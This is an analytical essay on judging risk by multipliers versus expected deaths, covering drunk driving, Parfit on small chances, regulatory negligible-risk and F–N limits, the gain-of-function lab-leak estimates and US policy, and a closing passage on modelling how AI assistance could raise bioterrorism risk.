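The probability of harm is often a fair sign of how careful someone has been. Helmreich and Pritchard observe that choosing conduct unlikely enough to cause harm can usually pass as a reasonable effort to prevent it, though they think this fails for one increasingly common type of injury. The ratio is also a reply to Husak's doubts about how serious drunk driving is, because a sober driver on a long trip is already taking ordinary care.

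Bhargava and Berkey defend a rule of this kind in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. It forbids using a means that imposes a significantly higher risk of death or injury on others than an available alternative that works about as well and is at most modestly more burdensome. They argue that this rule best explains why drunk driving is wrong. The rule does not forbid riding a motorcycle because of the danger to the rider, since it covers only risks to other people.

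Their rule compares two ways of reaching the same end, so it needs something like a multiplier. But they count even a 5% or 10% increase as significant when it affects a large population, and a multiplier does not depend on population size, so the harm count seems to decide what is significant. A 5% increase in the 23,000 deaths on American roads in 2012 without an impaired driver would add about 1,150 deaths. On an island with one road death every ten years, the same increase would add one death every 200 years.

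The standard of ordinary care can also change. Bhargava and Berkey argue that if self-driving cars became safer than ordinary cars and just as cheap and useful, driving oneself would become wrong for the same reason that driving drunk is. A careful driver's multiplier would then rise above 1 even though she drove as she always had. That result is reasonable if the question is whether she should switch to a self-driving car, but it would be strange to call her reckless as soon as such cars became available.

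A more serious problem is that a ratio can be large even when the added risk is tiny. A host who serves guests raw milk instead of pasteurised multiplies their risk of illness by about 840, but the added risk is only one in 11 million per serving, and few people would call the host reckless. The Model Penal Code avoids this problem by requiring a substantial risk as well as a gross deviation. But driving ten miles drunk has only about a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody else, so a minimum that would count as substantial in everyday speech would excuse the drunk driver as well as the host.

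Defenders of the multiplier can reply that "substantial" depends on what the person stands to gain, and that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger is too much to impose for the sake of a taxi fare. This view of blame is plausible, but it makes the multiplier only one of two conditions for blame, along with excess risk. People are also to blame only if they know, or should know, what they are doing, while a ban has to deal with hazards that are nobody's fault as well.

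### Parfit on very small chances

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore risks merely because they are tiny. He first made the argument in a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, against writers who thought that a utilitarian had no reason to vote. On one estimate, a vote in an American presidential election had a one-in-100-million chance of changing the result. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting was twice the average benefit per American of electing the better candidate. Voting was worthwhile if that average was more than half the burden of going to vote.

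The argument about danger has the same structure. Parfit conceded that people may reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death, but argued that a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would be making a terrible mistake. The longer version in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) adds that small chances also matter when people take them many times. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, each day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 1,000 such components in each of 100 reactors, a catastrophe would occur about every ten days.

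Parfit made a parallel argument about very small effects. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand wounded men in a desert share it equally. Each donor gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice, but together the donors relieve the men's terrible thirst. In the reverse case, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and the victims end up in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no one would notice the effect of that act alone.

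Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts this conclusion but finds Parfit's three main arguments for it highly questionable. The argument about small chances is stronger because nobody can plausibly deny that a very small chance is a chance, as Parfit pointed out, whereas someone can plausibly deny that an unnoticeable harm is a harm.

Take an act with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. That is roughly the danger to others of driving 13 miles sober, on Levitt and Porter's figures. Done once, it causes 0.0000001 expected deaths, and at $9.1 million a life the expected cost is 91 cents. Done a hundred million times, it causes:

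100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths

The expected cost is now $91 million, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. No single act has become more dangerous. The total of ten assumes, however, that each act endangers a different person, or at least that the risk is well spread:

| People who share the 100 million risks | Risks borne by each | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths |
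|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | about 1 in 100 | about 10 |
| 1 | 100,000,000 | over 99.99% | about 1 |

Judged by expected harm, the first two rows are equally bad. For an ex ante contractualist, each person in the first row has only a trivial objection, while each person in the second has a serious one. The last row has the fewest deaths but the strongest individual objection. We can't use a theory of culpability to rank the rows without knowing what ordinary care would have required.

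### Should regulators ignore negligible risks?

A negligible-risk level is a probability below which regulators do not act on a risk. One reason to set such a level is that regulators have limited attention. Inspectors who investigate one-in-a-billion hazards have less time for one-in-a-thousand hazards, and investigating a tiny risk can cost more than the losses expected from it.

Moral theories with absolute duties have a further reason to ignore very small chances. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, and any chance of doing so makes an act wrong, then almost every act is forbidden. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance under risk if they ignore sufficiently small chances. Ignoring such chances would also prevent expected-value reasoning from requiring people to give up a near-certain good for a minute chance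 of an enormous one, which strikes many people as fanatical.

Parfit argues against levels that are applied to one act at a time. A rule that ignored every risk below one in a million per act would ignore all hundred million acts in the example, and so all ten deaths. The result would also depend on how the regulator divided up the activity. Activity B adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, but only about 1 in 9 million an hour. A regulator who assessed it hour by hour could dismiss it, even though it causes 50,000 cases.

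Adding up each person's risk over a year, as Britain's nuclear regulator does, solves the problem of slicing. It would catch the cases in the second and third rows of the table if all the exposures fell within a year. The case in the first row would still pass, at a tenth of the British level, and ten people would die. A contractualist like Frick may accept this result because each person faces so little danger and may get something in return. Someone who cares about expected deaths should reject it unless saving those ten lives would cost too much.

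A negligible-risk level can survive this objection if the regulator derives it from a total:

negligible risk per act = expected deaths too few to investigate ÷ number of acts

If the regulator would overlook one expected death a year and people perform the act a hundred million times a year, the level is one in 100 million per act. The act in the example is ten times as dangerous, so the regulator has to consider it but need not ban it. Each act costs other people only 91 cents in expectation, and a trip that is worth more than that to the driver may be worth allowing a hundred million times.

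## How can a harm be counted that has almost never happened?

Nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that has not occurred, and a clean record rules out only fairly high probabilities. Analysts therefore estimate the probability of each step towards the catastrophe and multiply those probabilities, but this can go badly wrong. In a dispute over research that makes viruses more dangerous, scientists who started from the same accident records reached probabilities that differed by a factor of about 40 million. The US government then hired consultants, who resorted to ratios, and the government has since based its main decisions on neither a risk multiplier nor an expected death toll.

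### What a clean record proves

Suppose an activity has gone on for 50 years without a catastrophe. If the chance of one is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

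By the rule of three, fifty years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly probability of up to about 6%. At that upper limit, a catastrophe would happen roughly every 17 years on average. It would take 30,000 years without one to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

The 6% is only an upper limit, because the same record is also compatible with a chance of one in a billion. A best guess depends on what someone believed beforehand. A person who first thought every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely would put the yearly chance at 1 in 52. An engineer with good reasons to start from one in a million would hardly change her estimate.

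Counting years of operation across many sites lowers the limit for each site but not for the whole group. A hundred laboratories that work for 20 years without an accident provide 2,000 laboratory-years, so the limit for one laboratory falls to 0.15% a year. But if all hundred carry on, the limit for the group is 100 × 0.15% = 15% a year, the same as for a single site with 20 accident-free years. The rule also assumes that the danger has stayed the same, so a long safe history provides little evidence about a technique invented last year.

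### When a few events cause most of the expected deaths

The problem is worse when the rarest events are also the largest. Suppose a hazard causes accidents of three sizes:

| Deaths in the accident | How often it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance that 50 years include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once a year | 10 | Almost zero |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 years | 10 | 61% |
| 10,000,000 | Once in 10,000 years | 1,000 | 99.5% |

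The hazard causes an expected 1,020 deaths a year, 98% of them in the largest accidents. Yet someone who averaged 50 years of accurate records would probably report only 10 to 30 deaths a year, so more careful record-keeping would not correct the underestimate.

Laboratory accidents may follow this pattern. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 reported incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists more than 50 documented accidental exposures to especially dangerous pathogens from 1975 to 2016, including outbreaks of smallpox and SARS, and calls the death toll modest. It adds that the risk of starting a pandemic is probably low for one facility in one year but much higher over many facilities and years. The modest death toll is good evidence about ordinary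 accidents but very weak evidence about pandemics, which could kill more people in a year than all the recorded accidents together.

### Curves that plot frequency against deaths

Safety engineers show the whole range of accidents on an F–N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes usually rise in multiples of ten. The curve can only fall or stay level as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. Adding up its height at each whole number of deaths gives the expected deaths:

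expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and object to any site whose curve crosses it. This limit covers societal risk, which the limits on individual risk in British nuclear regulation do not.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts commonly extend that single point into a line on which the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The traditional Dutch guideline for industrial sites falls with the square of the number of deaths:

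| Accidents that kill at least | British line (0.01 ÷ N) | Dutch line (0.001 ÷ N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 people | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

If both lines are extended down to a single death, the British line permits single-death accidents 1,000 times as often as accidents that kill 1,000 people. It therefore gives 1,000 deaths in one accident the same weight as 1,000 separate deaths. The Dutch line permits single-death accidents a million times as often as thousand-death accidents, so it gives 1,000 deaths in one accident the same weight as a million separate deaths.

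Neither line limits expected deaths. Suppose a site's only possible accident kills exactly 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years. The site fails the British test, though it causes only 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A site whose curve ran exactly along the British line up to 1,000 deaths would pass, though it would cause about 0.075 expected deaths a year, six times as many. An operator could also get a failing site to pass by splitting it on paper into two sites that are assessed separately, much as a regulator can make a risk look negligible by assessing it hour by hour.

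### Should a large disaster count for more than its deaths?

One argument for giving large disasters extra weight is that they do harm that a death toll leaves out. A thousand casualties in one night can overwhelm a region's hospitals, so people die who would have survived a smaller accident. A town that loses a tenth of its residents may never recover, whereas a country that loses the same number in scattered road crashes carries on. After a disaster, governments also lose public trust that they may need in the next emergency.

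The argument against this weighting is that each victim loses a life, whether they die alone or with many others. If a government spends safety money where the Dutch line gives the most weight, it could prevent one expected death in a chemical explosion when the same money would have prevented 100 deaths in falls from ladders. The families of the people who fell would have good reason to object.

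An analyst can estimate the harms to hospitals and towns and add them to the total. Squaring the number of deaths is a crude substitute. It treats 1,000 deaths together as a thousand times as bad as 1,000 deaths apart, and nothing about the harm to hospitals suggests a difference that large. The best case for extra weight concerns disasters from which a society could not recover. No number of small accidents would do equivalent harm, but this consideration would start to matter only at a scale far beyond a factory explosion.

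### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

Around 2011, a Dutch team led by the virologist Ron Fouchier and an American team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the natural virus might start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered viruses could start one if they escaped. People usually call such work gain-of-function research, though the term also covers much harmless biology.

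Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to put a number on the danger:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an accidental infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby used American accident reports to estimate the chance of infection. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, laboratories reported 11 infections with closely regulated pathogens between 2004 and 2010, none of which killed anyone or spread to a second person. Four of the 11 occurred in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, and the records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, so Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of an infection at 0.2% or more per laboratory per year. From simulations and simpler models, they estimated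 a 5–60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. They assumed the pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected.

They concluded that a year of work in one laboratory had a 0.01–0.1% chance of killing between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, which they put at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. The figure of 2 million looks like a mistake, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is only 200 expected deaths. Their lowest inputs give about 17 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance of that is 1,700 expected deaths, close to their total of 2,000.

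Lipsitch and Inglesby got a higher estimate using records from one government institute, whose staff had 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per hundred full-time workers per year. From that rate they calculated between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker per year. They presented all these numbers as illustrations for others to challenge and modify, and noted that laboratories doing this research often have extra protections.

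Fouchier told a symposium in December 2014 that he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones. The next month he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015), using the same accident reports but adjusting for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

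The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, which breaks down as follows:

| Fouchier's change to the calculation | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (there were none), and counts them per worker | 14 |
| Stricter containment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 5 |
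| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The altered virus spreads less easily than a pandemic strain | 2 |

The table omits the number of deaths because Fouchier called the earlier death tolls unrealistic but did not offer his own. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, the most that the earlier inputs allow, his highest probability would give only about 0.05 expected deaths a year.

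### Which assumptions survive?

*Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) challenges the infection rate Fouchier started from. He took zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to show a rate below 1 in 2,044, or 0.05%. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is not far below the 0.2% he was disputing. Even that limit is too low, because many of those laboratory-years came from laboratories that did not work with viruses. If only half came from laboratories that did, the limit would be about 0.3%.

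They called the factor of 10 for containment arbitrary. They also argued that the accident records already included many vaccinated workers, so dividing again for vaccination counted the benefit twice. They thought it more realistic that vaccination and treatment would reduce the amount of virus a person passes on by a factor of 5 to 8, rather than 100. The factor of 100 for quarantine depends on somebody noticing the infection before it spreads, and in several past accidents nobody did.

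Their most important objection was that precautions can fail together. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly thought it was harmless or uncontaminated. When that happens, the people who receive the material may have no vaccine, no drugs and no reason to quarantine themselves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) similarly criticizes Fouchier for mostly discussing mechanical systems although human error is common. Staff mistakes in following procedures accounted for 69% of the 309 incidents mentioned earlier.

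Multiplying the precautions together, as Fouchier did, treats the failure of one as making the failure of the next no more likely. Suppose instead that one infection in 1,000 bypasses all of them. Keep his initial infection rate of 1 in 70,000 per worker, his ten workers and the original 5–60% chance of a pandemic:

10/70,000 × 1/1,000 × 5–60% = about 1 in 140 million to 1 in 12 million a year

That probability is still tiny, but it is nearly 3,000 times Fouchier's. For a pandemic at the top of the range, expected deaths rise from 0.05 a year to about 140. So a single unlikely way around the precautions matters more than whether quarantine cuts the risk by a factor of 50 or 100.

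Fouchier was right that an average across laboratories is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that risk assessors should give some credit for his precautions. But a figure of 33 billion years requires much more confidence in those precautions than the evidence supports. The original estimate, whose upper end is 700 times its lower end, is also too imprecise to settle much.

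Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this weakens the case for the research, because its supporters had said that changes found in ferrets would help identify natural viruses that threaten humans. If the ferret results do not apply to people, both the danger and the benefit are smaller. Fouchier still thought that scientists could learn a lot from ferrets about how viruses travel through the air, so on his view some benefit would remain.

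### Why the official assessment used ratios

The US National Institutes of Health paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. CIDRAP reports in *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* that the draft, published in December 2015, ran to 1,001 pages. The government had asked for an absolute estimate of the risk of an accident, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that, because data were missing, the firm was "forced to provide a relative, instead of absolute, measure of risk".

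The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source that had measured human error directly in biological laboratories, so they borrowed error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Yet human error dominated the risk. In one type of accident, a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an alarm as the equipment was to fail.

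A ratio avoids much of this problem. If workers make the same mistakes whichever virus they handle, the unknown accident rate appears on both sides and cancels:

(accident rate × chance of a pandemic from the altered virus × its deaths) ÷ (accident rate × chance of a pandemic from the natural virus × its deaths)

Casagrande (2016) summarises the results for the government's advisers in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. An altered flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits in the study would be less dangerous overall than the natural 1918 pandemic virus. Regulators could use this comparison to identify the few worrying experiments without knowing how often laboratories have accidents.

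The accident rate cancels out of a ratio of two viruses' risks only if laboratories take the same precautions with both. Gryphon estimated that work on the SARS virus, which laboratories handle more carefully, was only 0.03 times as likely to cause an accidental infection as work on seasonal flu. Other unknowns remain in the ratio because the chance of a pandemic also depends on how quickly public-health officials respond and how easily the virus spreads between people. Casagrande notes that nobody can calculate spread between people from spread between ferrets.

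The risk multiplier also depends heavily on the comparison. Natural bird flu spreads so poorly between people that it has almost no chance of starting a pandemic from a laboratory. An altered version that spread easily could have a multiplier in the thousands compared with its parent, but below 1 compared with the 1918 virus. The second comparison would make the experiment look acceptable only to someone who already accepted work on the 1918 virus. The agenda when Casagrande spoke to the National Academy of Sciences in February 2016 included whether to use that virus as the comparison.

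### From ratios back to deaths

Gryphon's draft did include a rough absolute estimate for ordinary flu research, which Gryphon itself called weak. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) explains that Gryphon knew of no accidental infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years, so for the estimate it assumed that three had gone unrecorded. The rule of three gives the same number as the upper limit on expected infections when none have been recorded. On that assumption, the laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

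Klotz combined this guess with Gryphon's ratios to estimate the danger of research on altered bird flu:

- The chance of an infection is 3 in 2,000 per laboratory-year for ordinary flu, multiplied by 0.03 for the stricter precautions of a SARS laboratory. That gives 0.0045%.
- Gryphon put the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic at 0.4%, so the chance of a pandemic is about 1 in 5.6 million.
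- A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would kill about 90 million people.

The result is 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz thinks the true figure is probably 50 times higher, because he believes Gryphon added an unnecessary step between the first infection and the pandemic. He argues that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers that it expected to kill 16 people a year, and he calls for a ban.

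The comparison with volunteers leaves out how widely the risk is spread. Among 7.3 billion people, 16.4 deaths a year is a yearly risk of about 2 in a billion per person, far below the one-in-a-million level at which Britain's nuclear regulator stops pressing for improvements. But most of those people never agreed to the risk, whereas a board would have required the volunteers' consent.

| Estimate | Chance of an accidental infection | Chance that it spreads | Yearly chance of a pandemic from one laboratory | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
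|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million | 16.4 |
| Fouchier | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.00025–0.003% | Below 1 in 33 billion | Not given |

No numerical limit can settle the dispute while the estimates are this far apart. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies an annual risk of death for each person on Earth of between 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 5,000, which runs from broadly acceptable to intolerable under the British nuclear limits. The societal-risk lines don't help much either. The British line, extended to a pandemic that kills 90 million people, permits a frequency of 1 in 9 billion a year. Klotz's estimate is about 1,600 times too high to meet that limit, while Fouchier's is low enough. Even Fouchier's estimate exceeds the Dutch line by a factor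 of more than 200 million. Engineers drew these lines for industrial sites, and at this scale the Dutch one would prohibit almost any work with a dangerous virus.

Other researchers have also turned the results in Gryphon's report back into absolute numbers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from the report a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind will cause a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016–0.8%. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, even without considering how reliable the accident rate was.

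Estimates can also go out of date quickly. According to Undark, Klotz estimated in 2012 that there was about a 50% chance of a pathogen escaping from one of the laboratories he studied within five and a half years, but he no longer stands by that figure.

### What the US government decided

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such experiments to stop voluntarily. Officials identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and exempted some of them within a few months. The announcement cited several recent accidents at federal laboratories and the need for a review, but gave no multiplier or expected number of deaths.

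The pause gave the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, time to recommend a policy. The panel first advised on how to design the risk assessment that Gryphon carried out, and then on how officials should judge individual proposals (NSABB, 2016). Lipsitch went further in January 2015, calling for an end to research on potential pandemic pathogens, which he described as "exceptionally risky" and of little public-health benefit, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time”*, a response to Klotz, Fouchier (2015) rejected such arguments as grounds for restricting one line of research.

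The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause that December. From then on, the health department had to review proposals before funding work expected to create or use an enhanced virus that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Gryphon had singled out a similar combination of traits. Reviewers had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well. The rules set no maximum probability, multiplier or number of expected deaths.

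In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend federal funding for it elsewhere at least until the new policy was complete. Under the order, institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. To justify these measures, the order cited the research's possible consequences, including widespread deaths and economic damage, but gave no estimate of how likely they were.

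The order gave the White House 120 days, until early September 2025, to produce the replacement policy. The suspension has no expiry date and is tied to that policy's completion, so its status in 2026 depends on whether the policy is finished.

None of these measures was strictly a ban, since they controlled federal funding but did not make the experiments a crime. The 2014 and 2025 decisions rested mainly on how bad an accident could be, and the 2017 rules on case-by-case judgement. Those approaches are understandable when experts disagree by a factor of millions. But severity alone is a poor test, because even ordinary research on the 1918 virus could, with enough bad luck, start a pandemic. A rule based only on the worst possible outcome would stop much of the work that produces vaccines.

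### When a ratio is better supported than an absolute estimate

A ratio is better supported when the largest unknown is the same for both options, as is common when scientists choose between two ways of answering one question. If a laboratory could study a harmless fragment of a virus instead of a live altered strain, its managers could tell which is safer without knowing how often staff have accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that benefits should also be compared with those of the alternative. The money spent on altered viruses could pay for other flu research, so only the benefit beyond what that research would provide counts in favour of the altered viruses. A safe substitute makes the case for prohibition much stronger, as a taxi home does for drunk driving.

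Sometimes there is no equally good substitute. Casagrande concluded that altered coronaviruses were essential for developing animals in which to study human disease, though scientists could use different methods for some other purposes. A ratio cannot show whether the benefit is worth the danger without the baseline risk, which here depends on an accident rate that nobody has measured well.

A break-even calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose a laboratory's work is worth $10 million a year, a pandemic would kill 90 million people, and a government values each life at only $1 million. The work is worth its risk only if:

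yearly chance of a pandemic < $10 million ÷ (90 million × $1 million) = about 1 in 9 million

Fouchier's estimate is far below that limit, Klotz's is above it by less than a factor of two, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's is far above it. A government would need a lower probability if it valued lives more highly, and could accept a higher one if it expected the research to prevent a natural pandemic.

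Comparing laboratory accidents with natural pandemics does not avoid the problem. Fouchier points out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a yearly chance of roughly 3.3%, and concludes that the next one is far more likely to come from nature. But if each of the 14 laboratories doing this kind of bird-flu research in 2017 carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, together they would make a pandemic only 1.04 to 1.4 times as likely in a given year, yet cause between 28,000 and 20 million expected deaths a year.

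Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledge that their ratios left this question open, and that the lack of absolute numbers distracted from the policy debate because nobody could agree on what level of risk was acceptable to begin with. They propose that laboratories report near misses as well as infections, as American aviation has done since a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. Mistakes that could lead to a pandemic would appear in these records often enough to count, even though a pandemic may never appear, and analysts could replace some of the guessed factors of 10 and 100 with measured ones. NSABB recommended such a database in 2016, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not address it.

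## How much could AI raise the risk of a man-made epidemic?

One detailed estimate is that AI able to coach amateurs through laboratory work could raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody has shown that an AI system can coach amateurs this way. In a trial of mid-2025 AI models, novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks slightly less often than novices without it.

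Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves people's success at a harmful task. Even a large uplift in laboratory work may raise the chance of an epidemic by much less, because an attacker also has to want an epidemic, avoid police attention and release something that spreads.

### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that access to information is only one part of the path to an attack, and that researchers had no detailed model or data connecting such access to real harm. Righetti, of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, tries to make that connection in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considers only attacks in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He leaves out governments, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so his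 figures do not cover all the biological risk from AI.

His model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × share who could make the virus × share who would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory × share who would try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The estimate counts people as having the means if they could afford the attempt, and divides them into three groups by education. The share who could make the virus is the share who would succeed with a working laboratory and no interference. A separate figure covers real-world obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. People count as trying if they would spend at least a month on it. The estimate gives an attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, defined as one that kills at least 10,000 people, and assumes that such an epidemic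 would kill 2.5 million on average.

In his main scenario, future AI passes two tests. A randomised trial finds that it enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a flu virus within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Assuming that companies add no new safeguards, he changes the inputs as follows:

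| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million, rising to 0.06 | 0.01 per million, rising to 0.02 |

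(Some of his tables label the third row as the share of people caught or stopped, but the figures are success rates.)

The evidence is weakest on how many people would try. Records of past terrorism suggest about one attempt a year per 100 million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti uses as a rough comparison, are nearly ten times as common per person. Public records could also miss most attempts. They imply about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti the true figure was over ten a year.

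### Why an elevenfold increase becomes sevenfold

Eleven people then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges:

| Estimate | Without the AI coach | With the AI coach | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti: people capable of an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 11 |
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 7 |
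| Righetti: deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7 |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 6 |
| Reviewers: deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 4 |

On Righetti's central figures, an epidemic every 670 years or so would become one every 95 years. The number of capable people rises more than the chance of an epidemic because AI would help amateurs most, while trained biologists are the likeliest attackers. Multiplying his central inputs for each group shows the effect. (The totals differ somewhat from his published figures, which are medians from 100,000 simulations.)

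| Group | Capable people | Expected attacks per year | Multiplier for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 19,500, rising to 39,000 | 0.0059, rising to 0.0117 | 2 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 52,000, rising to 572,000 | 0.0016, rising to 0.0343 | 22 |
| Other people | 52,000, rising to 520,000 | 0.0005, rising to 0.0104 | 20 |
| Everyone | 123,500, rising to 1.13 million | 0.0079, rising to 0.0564 | 7 |

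Before the AI arrives, PhDs are 16% of capable people but account for 74% of expected attacks, because he assumes that they are 10 to 30 times as likely to try as anyone else. AI only doubles their success rate. The overall multiplier is an average of the multipliers for the groups, weighted by how much of the baseline risk each group causes:

overall multiplier = 0.74 × 2 + 0.20 × 22 + 0.07 × 20 = about 7

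Part of that multiplier of seven comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many amateurs would try if they knew AI could help them succeed. No laboratory trial could test this assumption, and without it the multiplier would be about 4.3. Skill and willingness also amplify each other's effect on deaths. In his simulations, annual deaths stay below 10,000 if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, annual deaths exceed 100,000.

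The multiplier also depends on how much more likely PhDs are to attack. If capable people in every group were equally willing at the start, the same AI would multiply the risk by about 18. If PhDs were 100 times as willing as graduates, rather than 10 times, the multiplier would be about 2.7.

By contrast, an error that affects every group equally changes the death toll but not the multiplier. Suppose everyone is ten times as likely to try as Righetti thinks. The multiplier remains 7, but the AI now raises the toll from 20,000 to 140,000 deaths a year, adding 120,000 instead of 12,000. The unknown willingness cancels out of the ratio, as the unknown accident rate did when consultants compared two viruses in the same laboratory. The overlap between the ranges in the table therefore does not mean that the AI might make no difference, because if willingness is low, it is low both with and without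 the AI.

AI does not change the last two inputs in this scenario, so deaths rise by the same factor as the chance of an epidemic. In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the toll reaches 52,000 because the average epidemic now kills 10 million people. Compared with the baseline, an epidemic is about 9 times as likely and the toll is 26 times as high, so the increase in likelihood alone does not account for most of the additional harm.

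### Medians, averages and reviewers

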